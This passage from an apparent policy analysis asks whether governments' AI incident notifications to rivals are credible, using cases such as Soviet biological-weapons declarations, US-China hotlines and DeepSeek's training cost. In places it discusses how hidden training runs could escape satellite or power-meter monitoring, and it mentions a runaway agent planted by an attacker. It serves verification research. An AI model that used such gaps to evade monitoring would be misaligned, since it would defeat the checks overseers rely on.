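A cover sheet lets a government mark any form "Nothing to declare". It can thus claim that "nothing else happened" with a single tick.

Roughly 20 governments took part in the Biological Weapons Convention's (BWC) confidence-building measures in 1987. According to *BWC confidence-building measures* (Shearer, Potter and colleagues, 2024), fewer than half of the members filed declarations in any year until 2021. In 2023, 104 filed, but only 31 let the public read their declarations. By September 2025 the record for a single year was 113, or about 60 per cent of the 189 members, and 108 had already filed in 2025. Regular deadlines should make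 a missing declaration informative, but it is weak evidence that a government is hiding something when some 76 governments file nothing, many because they lack the staff.

The Soviet Union filed declarations from the start, while running the largest biological weapons programme in history. Much of the work was done inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation for drugs and vaccines. The Soviet declarations named several of the institutes involved but presented their work as protection against disease. Soviet officials had already lied about a 1979 anthrax leak from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk that killed at least 66 people. They blamed the outbreak on contaminated meat.

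The US government did not believe the Soviet declarations. The Reagan administration had publicly accused Moscow since 1984 of keeping an offensive biological weapons programme. However, some Western scientists found it plausible that contaminated meat had caused the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, as Moscow claimed. Intelligence agencies badly underestimated the programme until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. The governments that distrusted Moscow most had not believed its false declarations, but they had lacked proof.

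The lie had few immediate consequences for the Soviet Union. President George H. W. Bush and the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, raised the matter with Gorbachev in private because they wanted his cooperation on German unification and on other weapons. American and British experts visited four sites in January 1991, where their hosts misled them again. Under the reputation view, exposure deters a lie only if the receiver then withdraws something the sender values. The United States and Britain had too much to gain from the relationship to do that.

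The case also complicates the costly-signal view. Gorbachev's government ran the secret programme while it was making its reassuring cuts in troops and missiles. The West was right to take those cuts as evidence that he didn't plan to invade Europe, but they weren't evidence of what his biologists were doing. The models with two types of sender leave out the possibility that a government is restrained in one field and not in another.

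In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme existed and ordered it ended. Russia declared that year that an offensive programme had run from 1946 to March 1992, but it gave few details and did not admit to any stockpile. Russian officials have since backed away from the admission. In its yearly compliance report of April 2024, the US State Department concluded that Russia and North Korea both had offensive programmes. It could not determine whether China had eliminated the programme that American officials believe it once had. China has filed declarations since 1989 without ever reporting an offensive programme. The US findings are a rival's judgements and rest largely on secret evidence, so outsiders can't check them or the declarations.

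American declarations have had gaps too. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed several secret biodefence projects. In one, the Pentagon had built a small germ factory from commercially available equipment. The US government called the work defensive but had not declared it. A receiver that had found the factory first would have struggled to tell this omission from Soviet omissions.

Many of the 53 diplomats and experts whom Shearer and colleagues interviewed doubted that governments would use the forms to report anything incriminating, or anything that others could not learn elsewhere. Nobody is responsible for comparing the declarations or asking governments about gaps in theirs. Much dangerous research now takes place in ordinary laboratories that the forms may miss, and news of outbreaks appears online long before the declarations arrive. Even requests for more openness arouse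 suspicion. When Russia proposed in 2022 that governments also declare military biological work abroad, one interviewee was interested in the information but could not take the proposal seriously, because it seemed politically motivated and someone might twist the answers into disinformation.

Other interviewees said the declarations are useful even if nobody believes them, because to fill in the forms officials have to find out what their own country's laboratories are doing and who runs them. CBW Events, which reports on the treaty's meetings, made the same point in its account of the August 2025 session. This helps an honest government that is unsure whether "nothing else happened" is true. In the earlier example of 30 laboratories, if a yearly survey raised the government's confidence in each one from 98 to 99.5 per cent, its confidence in all of them would rise from 55 to 86 per cent.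 Its statement to a rival would then be more reliable, though a dishonest government could still make the same statement.

Analysts can also compare the declarations with satellite images, scientific papers and defectors' accounts. A high-security laboratory is more suspicious if a government left it off its list than if nobody had asked about it. And a new vaccine factory is less likely to alarm a neighbour if the government has declared it.

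These benefits are real but modest. Shearer and colleagues mostly interviewed delegations from countries that file declarations regularly, so the answers probably lean in the declarations' favour. Even so, the researchers conclude that the declarations have not meaningfully increased confidence that governments obey the treaty.

### Crisis lines between Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments set up a telephone line between their leaders in 1998 and a Defense Telephone Link between their militaries in 2008. Both have a poor reputation, mostly because China has not answered, which is a different problem from answering and not believing the caller.

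| Episode | Did the two sides talk? | Did the listener believe the explanation? |
|---|---|---|
| Embassy bombing, 1999 | Not at first | No |
| Aircraft collision, 2001 | Not at first | They disputed who was to blame |
| War scare, 2020 | Yes | Unknown |
| Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, 2022 | Not over the defence link | There was no message to judge |
| Balloon over the United States, 2023 | Not over the defence link | Not fully |

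In May 1999, during NATO's war over Kosovo, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. Calls on the direct line between the two countries' leaders went unanswered, and President Clinton reached President Jiang Zemin only a week later. In June an American envoy flew to Beijing to explain that planners had relied on faulty maps and meant to hit a different building. China rejected the explanation. The United States paid $4.5 million to the victims and their families and $28 million for the building, and the CIA dismissed an officer. These steps did not persuade China either, and a government that had bombed the embassy on purpose could easily have taken the same steps.

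The leaders' line failed again after a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided in April 2001. The military link went unused in August 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and again during the balloon incident of February 2023. Elmgren and Koh note that China never formally suspended the link, but it cancelled several military dialogues over Pelosi's visit, which left the link effectively unusable. They see this as part of a broader signal of displeasure. If a government uses silence to show displeasure, its rival cannot also take silence to mean there is nothing to report.

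The balloon incident also involved a claim much like those an AI channel would carry. China said publicly that the balloon was a civilian weather airship that had blown off course. The United States called it a spy balloon and shot it down. Months later, President Biden said that it had blown off course, and the Pentagon assessed that it had not collected intelligence while over the country. Washington never accepted that it was a civilian craft. China's statement thus seems to have been correct that the balloon had drifted off course but wrong about its purpose, and Washington had little reason to believe either part when it had to decide how to respond.

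The US reportedly once used the military link to try to reassure China. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, recounts that US officials learned in 2020 that the Chinese military feared a surprise American attack. General Mark Milley, the most senior US officer, allegedly told his Chinese counterpart that he would call ahead if an attack were coming. No attack came, but that doesn't show whether the call reassured anyone. Ruhl points out that most crisis messages are classified, so the public record may contain more failures than successes.

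A message can be easier to believe when it explains something the recipient can already see, as one sent over the older line between Washington and Moscow did during the Six-Day War of 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson used the line to tell the Soviet premier that US carrier aircraft were flying towards the ship only to investigate. The premier passed the message on to Egypt. Soviet warships were shadowing the American fleet, so they could watch where the aircraft went. A notice of a missile launch has the same advantage, which most messages about an accident inside an AI laboratory would lack.

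The unanswered calls are therefore weak evidence of whether Beijing would believe an AI notification. They show that a channel can fail before credibility becomes an issue, and that it is most likely to fail in a political crisis. The military link is also slow, needing 48 hours' notice to arrange a call, according to Elmgren and Koh.

### DeepSeek's stated training cost

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a language model that performed nearly as well as the leading American models. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) put the cost of training at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours of chip time at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The chips were 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market under American export rules. DeepSeek stated in the same passage that the figure excluded earlier research and trial runs.

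For a month the figure attracted little attention outside the field. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model built on V3 that reasons step by step, and DeepSeek's app became hugely popular. A week later Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent in a day, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), an article on a later model. TechSpot's *DeepSeek AI costs far exceed $5.5 million claim* attributes the record loss of about $600 billion to the belief that DeepSeek had matched its rivals for a fraction of their spending. But investors were also reacting to R1's quality, low price and free release, so the fall doesn't measure how far they trusted the figure.

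President Trump called DeepSeek's release a "wake-up call" for American industry. Howard Lutnick, then his nominee for commerce secretary, told senators that DeepSeek had found ways around export controls. Italy blocked the app and Taiwan barred officials from using it over concerns about data protection and security, not the training cost.

The main challenge to the figure came on 31 January, when Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, called it a very narrow portion of the total. They estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H800, and had spent about $1.6 billion on servers. That is almost 290 times DeepSeek's figure, but it covers machines that DeepSeek shared with its parent, a hedge fund, and that also handled trading, research and customers' requests. The V3 run would have occupied about 4 per cent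 of the 50,000 chips.

American officials told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s, a chip that Nvidia could not legally sell to China. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, which are less powerful, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*.

Outsiders could test part of the claim because DeepSeek had published the model and described how it was built. A common rule of thumb puts the computing needed for training at six operations for each active parameter (an adjustable number that the model uses to process a given piece of text) and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. For V3 that gives

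6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* (2025) found that DeepSeek's chips could have completed the training run in the stated time at about 23 per cent of their maximum speed. That speed is unremarkable, and the run was, if anything, more expensive than one would expect. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predicted about 2.5 million chip-hours from its own formulas, close to the reported 2.8 million.

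These calculations show that the stated hours would have been enough, contrary to the view that the figure was impossible. They do not prove that DeepSeek used no more, because training the same model would have taken twice as long if the chips had run half as efficiently.

In November 2026 Will DePue added physical evidence in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. Training starts from random numbers, and the way a chip generates them leaves traces in the finished model. DePue's method was right about all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. It matched V3 to the Hopper generation, as DeepSeek had said, but it cannot tell an H800 from an H100, so the officials' accusation remains unresolved. It matched V4, which DeepSeek released in April 2026, to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which need an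 American licence for export to China. The evidence that DeepSeek was accurate about V3's chips therefore does not show how it obtained the chips for later models.

DeepSeek disclosed more about R1 in a *Nature* paper in September 2025. The extra training had used 512 H800s for about 198 hours and then about 80 hours, plus 5,000 chip-hours to prepare data. That comes to about 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* noted that this came on top of the roughly $6 million for V3. The supplementary material in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also revealed that the company had used A100s, another restricted chip, for preparatory experiments on a smaller model. This doesn't show that DeepSeek broke any rules, because its parent had bought 10,000 A100s in 2021, before the restrictions, but it does show that DeepSeek's earlier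 account was incomplete.

Nobody has established the full cost of DeepSeek's V3. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* cites outside estimates from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes another open model, reports how long training took instead of a single dollar figure, partly because such figures leave out much of the work.

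On the available evidence, DeepSeek's statement was probably accurate about the run it described. Some receivers disbelieved it, and others took it to mean that $5.6 million was all it took to build the model, a much larger claim that DeepSeek had not made. A rival government that wanted to know how much computing power China had would have learned very little from the figure, even if it could have verified every chip-hour. Outsiders could check as much as they did only because DeepSeek made the model freely available, and they would have nothing to test if a laboratory reported the cost of a secret internal model.

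### Private die rolls

Experiments show that individuals don't always lie when they would benefit, although most of the theory in this field assumes that senders do. In a design that Urs Fischbacher and Franziska Föllmi-Heusi introduced in 2013, a person rolls a die in private, reports the result, and receives money in proportion to the number reported. The researchers never see the die, so they can't identify individual liars, but they can tell how far a whole group has exaggerated by comparing its reports with how often each number should come up.

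*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 studies of this kind, with 44,390 people in 47 countries. On a scale where 0 is the average payment if everyone tells the truth and 1 is the payment if everyone claims the maximum, the average result was 0.234. If a die paid a dollar per spot, people would earn $3.50 on average by reporting honestly and $6 by always claiming a six. These subjects would have earned about $4.09, giving up roughly three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying.

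That doesn't mean three-quarters of them told the truth, because some lied by less than they could have. In most of the experiments with a six-sided die, people reported a five more often than chance would produce, perhaps because a six looks suspicious. When people reported many times, fewer than one in 20 claimed the best result every time, as Abeler and colleagues note on the study's website. Larger rewards made hardly any difference, though no one could gain more than about $50.

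Abeler and colleagues also ran new experiments, with more than 1,600 people, to find out why people hold back from lying. In one, people drew from an urn and won money if they reported a winning draw. When the researchers raised the chance of a winning draw from 10 to 60 per cent, the share of people who lied about a losing one rose by almost 30 percentage points. A false report of a win is less suspicious when wins are common. Similarly, if serious AI accidents are rare, everybody expects to read "no accident this month", and an official who writes it falsely attracts little suspicion.

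In the other experiment, people lied less when the researchers could see the true result, even though subjects were anonymous and faced no penalty. Abeler and colleagues conclude that people want both to be honest and to appear honest. An auditor or a permanent record might therefore discourage some false reports even without a fine.

The experiments did not test whether a rival would believe such reports, because no receiver had to decide how to respond. The subjects also had no opponent and no country to protect. Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, in *The Truth About Lies*, reviewed 565 experiments of four kinds, including games in which one person can mislead another, because earlier findings about when people lie partly contradicted each other.

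Lying becomes more common when people can share the responsibility. Ori Weisel and Shaul Shalvi (2015) had pairs of people roll a die one after the other, and paid them only if they reported the same number. Honest pairs would match in 16.7 per cent of rounds, but these pairs reported a match in 81.5 per cent. A false notification would also be the work of several people. An engineer might leave out a detail, a lawyer might soften a sentence, and the minister who signs the message might believe it is true.

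Politicians may also be less reluctant to lie than other people. Katharina Janezic and Aina Gallego (2020) asked Spanish mayors to toss a coin and report the result. Significantly more of them reported the winning side than chance would predict, and those who did were more likely to win re-election. The mayors stood to gain only a report on the study's findings, so the result doesn't show how they would behave in a crisis. But it suggests that voters don't reliably remove people who find lying easy.

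A government can also choose who sends the message. If one person in 20 would lie for the full gain, a group of 20 officials has a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of including at least one such person. The scruples of the others can prevent the lie only if one of them objects or talks.

In *Why Leaders Lie* (2011), the political scientist John Mearsheimer found surprisingly few historical cases of leaders lying to other governments, and more of leaders lying to their own people. The rarity of lies between governments offers little comfort, however, because he attributes it to distrust. Governments rarely take each other's word on important matters, so a lie to a rival seldom achieves much.

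Individual honesty may do more to expose a false notification than to prevent one. Suppose 200 people know about a secret training run and each has a 1 per cent chance of revealing it in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 87 per cent (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). But the chance that any one insider will reveal a secret varies enormously between countries. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, had tens of thousands of staff and operated for about 15 years before Pasechnik defected. By contrast, insiders at OpenAI revealed within a year that the company had not delivered the computing power it had promised to safety research.

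## Where the views part: the same notifications under different assumptions

Sceptics and defenders of AI notifications disagree mainly about four things. The first is how long secrets last. Sceptics expect them to last as long as the Soviet biological weapons programme's did, while defenders expect them to leak as quickly as OpenAI's broken promise to its safety researchers did. The other three are the sender's bias, how much the sender could gain by misleading a rival, and the penalty it would face at home if caught.

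### When a change of belief changes a decision

A notification can make a government think better of its rival and still be of no use to it. Suppose the receiver is deciding whether to hold back, perhaps by postponing a large training run. Compared with going ahead, holding back gains it 1 if its rival is restrained and loses it 4 if its rival is exploiting. If p is its belief that the rival is restrained, it should hold back when

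p × 1 > (1 − p) × 4

so p has to be above 0.8. A receiver that starts at 0.6 has odds of 1.5 to 1 and needs 4 to 1. By Bayes' rule, only a message with a likelihood ratio above 4/1.5, or about 2.7, will change what it does. Even if every restrained sender notifies, no more than 37.5 per cent of exploiting ones may do so.

If half of the exploiting senders notify, the receiver's belief rises from 0.6 to 0.75 and it still goes ahead, so the reassurance value, meaning what the receiver gains from better decisions, is zero. If only 20 per cent of them notify, its belief rises to 0.88 and it holds back. Out of 100 such rivals, it holds back against 60 restrained ones, gaining 60, and 8 exploiting ones, losing 32. The total gain is 28, or 0.28 per rival. At exactly 37.5 per cent, the gains and losses cancel, so the receiver is no better or worse off for acting on the notification.

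The starting belief matters a great deal:

| Belief before the message | Likelihood ratio needed | Most exploiting senders that may notify | Reassurance value if 20% of them notify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9.3 | 11% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 25% | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 2.7 | 37.5% | 0.28 |
| 0.7 | 1.7 | 58% | 0.46 |

A receiver that starts above 0.8 would hold back anyway, so it benefits only when a sender fails to notify. If it starts at 0.85 and half of the exploiting senders fail to notify, it can tell from their silence not to hold back against them, which is worth 0.3 on average.

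The threshold also depends on the decision. In Patell and Guest's model, the receiver is choosing whether to start a war before its rival gains a decisive lead. If it would lose 50 from war and 100 from domination, it attacks only if it thinks domination is more likely than not. A receiver that put the probability of restraint at 0.45 would need a likelihood ratio of just over 1.2 to call off the attack. A notification that half of all exploiting senders would also send would be enough, though it was no use to the government considering a delay.

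People seem to need more reassurance than the arithmetic implies. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested Kydd's theory of reassurance on 321 people, nearly all students. Pairs of players, each either benign or hostile, chose twice whether to cooperate, and the stakes of the first choice varied. When the first stakes were a fifth of the second, benign players made less than 60 per cent of the cooperative first moves. When the first stakes were double the second, they made nearly 85 per cent. If about half the players were benign, those shares correspond to likelihood ratios below 1.5 and of about 5.7, so only the high-stakes gesture would raise a receiver's belief that the sender is benign from 0.6 to above 0.8. The payoffs made cooperation worthwhile for a benign player that thought its partner more likely than not to cooperate. But when each player had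 only a one in three chance of being benign, 60 to 80 per cent of benign pairs failed to cooperate in the second round, even at the intermediate stakes that should have suited them best.

### What an exploiting sender weighs up

Whether few enough exploiting senders notify depends on what a false notification is worth to them. A sender wins a prize if its rival believes the lie. It may also suffer a loss of its own when the rival acts on the lie, as it would if a fault that it had called harmless spread back to its own models. The larger this loss is relative to the prize, the smaller the sender's bias. If the lie comes out in time, the sender forfeits the prize and pays a penalty, mostly at home, though the penalty can include lost trust abroad. Lying pays when

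(1 − exposure chance) × prize > exposure chance × penalty + own loss

The receiver doesn't know how much its rival values the prize, so suppose that value is equally likely to be anything from zero to 10. If a sender has a 0.6 chance of exposure, a penalty of 5 and no loss of its own, it lies only when it values the prize at more than (0.6 × 5)/0.4, or 7.5. A quarter of exploiting senders therefore lie.

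The next table applies this to three notifications, using illustrative numbers. In every row the receiver starts at 0.6 and needs 0.8, and all restrained senders notify.

| Notification | Assumptions | Own loss | Exposure chance | Largest prize | Penalty | Exploiting senders that notify | Receiver's new belief | Holds back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The runaway agent was an accident" | Sceptic's | 1 | 0.2 | 10 | 1 | 85% | 0.64 | No |
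| | Defender's | 6 | 0.2 | 10 | 5 | 12.5% | 0.92 | Yes |
| "Our fine-tuning run was for defence" | Sceptic's | 0 | 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 99% | 0.60 | No |
| | Defender's | 0 | 0.6 | 10 | 5 | 25% | 0.86 | Yes |
| "Our new training method gives us only a small lead" | Sceptic's | 0 | 0.1 | 60 | 1 | Over 99% | 0.60 | No |
| | Defender's | 0 | 0.3 | 3 | 5 | 29% | 0.84 | Yes |

### A runaway agent described as an accident

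In this case the exploiting sender is an attacker that planted the agent on purpose, and holding back means not retaliating. The verdict depends on the figure assumed for the attacker's own loss. If the sceptic accepts the defender's figure of 6 for this loss and changes nothing else, the share of attackers that send the message falls from 85 to 22.5 per cent, and the receiver's belief reaches 0.87. If the sceptic accepts only the defender's figure for the penalty, 75 per cent of attackers still send the message, and the belief reaches only 0.67.

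What an attacker loses by sending a notification depends mainly on timing, because an early warning would ruin the attack but a late apology would not. The sceptic and the defender are therefore partly talking about different messages, and the receiver can tell which kind it has received.

The defender's case is weaker if honest governments are slow. If only 60 per cent of them manage to send an early warning, the warning reassures only if no more than 22.5 per cent of attackers send one too. On the defender's figures, the receiver's belief that the sender is honest is still 0.88, which is high enough. But for a sceptic who had conceded only the attacker's loss, it would be exactly 0.8, where the receiver gains nothing by holding back.

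Current law does little to speed up warnings. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, examined how reporting rules would handle ten incidents and variations on them. They found that under the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, developers mostly have to report an incident only if it has caused actual harm. A government might therefore not hear of a near miss at its own laboratories, and could warn a rival only if someone volunteered the news. Gomez and colleagues propose that a stolen model or a loss of control should trigger a report even if no one has been harmed yet. Their precedent is the World Health Organization's rule that governments must report any case of smallpox. If two rivals adopted such a list of triggers, more of their honest warnings would arrive early.

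### A notice of a fine-tuning run

Suppose a government tells its rival that it has fine-tuned a model to find flaws in software so that engineers can repair them. A government that wanted the flaws for attacks would describe the run in the same way, and it would lose nothing if the rival relaxed. Only the chance of exposure and the penalty can deter the lie, and each has little effect without the other. If the sceptic accepts the defender's exposure chance of 0.6 but keeps a penalty of 1, 85 per cent of senders that intend to exploit the flaws lie. With the defender's penalty and the sceptic's exposure chance, 94 per cent lie. With both of the defender's figures, the share falls to 25 per cent.

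The sceptic's figure of 0.1 is realistic for a small run. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that one recent model's final run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers, took 763 chip-hours, and its earlier training on example answers took about 17,205. With 64 chips, these stages would take about 12 hours and 11 days. The figures leave out tests and failed runs, but the scale is tiny compared with what outsiders can find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and may miss smaller ones. Leaks are also unlikely, because a small run needs few people. If ten people know its real purpose and each has a 1 per cent chance of revealing it within a year, the chance that at least one does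 is just under 0.1.

Small runs also matter for safety. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) points out that a little fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards while staying below any limit on computing power.

Fine-tuning at the leading laboratories can be much larger. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that once the first stage of training has produced a strong enough model, a growing share of the computing budget should go to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 partly because OpenAI concentrated on training after the first stage. However, *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) still gives the first stage the largest share of an ideal budget. A rival is more likely to learn about these large runs because they occupy more chips and staff, but it would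 have to tell them apart from ordinary work for customers.

Equipment at the site could do that. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) showed that a power meter outside the chips can reveal training hidden among the ordinary work of answering users. When the run is long, the method catches most such attempts within a day. A 12-hour run might end before it is caught, and the meter does not show what the model is learning. Still, the result makes an exposure chance of 0.6 plausible for large runs.

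The receiver should hold back only if the chance of exposure is at least 0.56 with a penalty of 5, or at least 0.86 with a penalty of 1. The defender can get chances this high mainly by assuming that the rival has a meter in the building, and a government that agrees to a meter has made its notification partly checkable. For a small run with no outside access, the sceptic has the stronger argument.

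### A statement about an algorithmic advance

The hardest of the three claims to believe is a government's claim that its new training method gives it only a small lead. To believe it, the sceptic would have to accept all three of the defender's figures, for the prize, the chance of exposure and the penalty. Accepting any two leaves the receiver's belief below 0.65.

The most important disagreement is about how much a secret training method is worth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the computing power used for the largest models grows about 5 times a year, and cites an estimate that better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 2 to 6 each year. Together, these increase the effective computing behind the best models by a factor of 10 to 30 each year. At that pace, a secret method that halves the computing needed for training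 is worth about two and a half to three and a half months of progress. One that cuts it tenfold is worth 8 to 12 months, which could double the American lead as Amodei estimates it.

Estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools four of them and arrives at about 2.5 times a year, while *The Closing Window* (2026) cites figures from 3 to 60. At the higher rates, a single advance gives a shorter lead because rivals are improving faster too. At 60 times a year, halving the cost of training would give a lead of only about six weeks.

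The defender can also cite *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), which compared the test scores of 809 models released between 2022 and 2025. At the frontier, differences in computing power explained 80 to 90 per cent of the differences in performance, so a secret method without more chips would be unlikely to bring a decisive lead. Among smaller models, however, some developers used computing power up to 61 times as efficiently as others. A government that wanted a cheap, specialised model for hacking might gain a lot from such a method.

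An advance may also be worth more to whichever side has more chips. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) traced 88 per cent of the efficiency gains they could account for, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes whose benefits depended on the amount of computing power. One was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. In their experiments, the transformer was about 8 times as efficient at reaching an easy target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. A laboratory that tested a similar advance only on small models would underestimate it, so a government could report in good faith that its lead was small and be wrong.

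The defender's exposure chance of 0.3 depends on how easily ideas spread. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) list publications, rumours and analysis of a model's behaviour among the ways competitors learn what works. But *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that a leading company may be able to keep some innovations from spreading. The experiments behind an advance also don't stand out from a company's other research. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024, and 12 and 23 per cent at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax over slightly later periods. Most of the rest went on experiments and other research.

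That split gives honest governments a reason to keep quiet as well, because a rival that learns what works can copy it for a fraction of the original cost. If only half of restrained senders will say anything about a new method, while exploiting senders, who can mislead, still notify 29 per cent of the time on the defender's figures, the receiver's belief reaches only 0.72. The notification fails to reassure even though the defender was right about all four quantities.

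### Observations that would settle the disputes

The sender's bias would show in how governments used an incident channel. The defender's best evidence would be a government that warned its rival early about something embarrassing the rival had not found, and asked for precautions the rival could easily take. A few reports of trivial faults would prove nothing. If governments sent warnings only after the rival had discovered the problem, or regularly asked the rival to shut down its best models, the sceptic would be right. This test was not yet possible when EconoTimes published *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* on 11 November, because the channel was still a plan. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before they face an emergency. Regular use would also give each government a record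 for judging the other's warnings.

Governments could measure the exposure chance without waiting for a real lie. Each could carry out ten harmless fine-tuning runs at times of its choosing, deposit a sealed list of them with a third party, and let the other try to identify them. The chance of finding four or more is about 1 per cent if the true exposure chance is 0.1, and about 95 per cent if it is 0.6. Daley proposes joint tests of what monitoring systems can detect, what secrets they leak and how quickly they give warning. Speed matters because a government can no longer prevent anything if it learns of a forbidden run after the other side has finished and copied the model. In such an exercise, the hiding side might not use its best tricks, and the searching side might pretend to have missed runs to protect a spy.

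Evidence about the prize will accumulate even if no one sets up a test. Mertens and colleagues' data end in March 2025, before much of the recent growth in reinforcement learning. If a repeat of their analysis on newer models found that computing power explained only half of the differences at the frontier, the sceptic's large prize would look more plausible. It would also look more plausible if a developer with more chips pulled ahead of its rivals and stayed ahead for a year. If rivals usually matched new methods within a few months, the defender's figure would be closer to the truth. Patell and Guest add that a rival needs to trust a government's restraint only while the government's lead lasts, so a short lead makes a promise easier to believe as well as shrinking the prize.

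The penalty at home is the hardest quantity to observe, because someone must first lie and be caught. A minister's resignation or a large fine after a false AI notice to a rival would support the defender, but only if the lie had served the country's interests. Voters who punished a lie that had backfired might be angry about the failure rather than the lie. In the fine-tuning example, with an exposure chance of 0.6, the penalty has to be at least 42 per cent of the largest prize. A successful case under SB 53 against a company that had lied about its risks would show that developers can expect some punishment, but a $1 million fine would be far less than 42 per cent of a prize worth billions.
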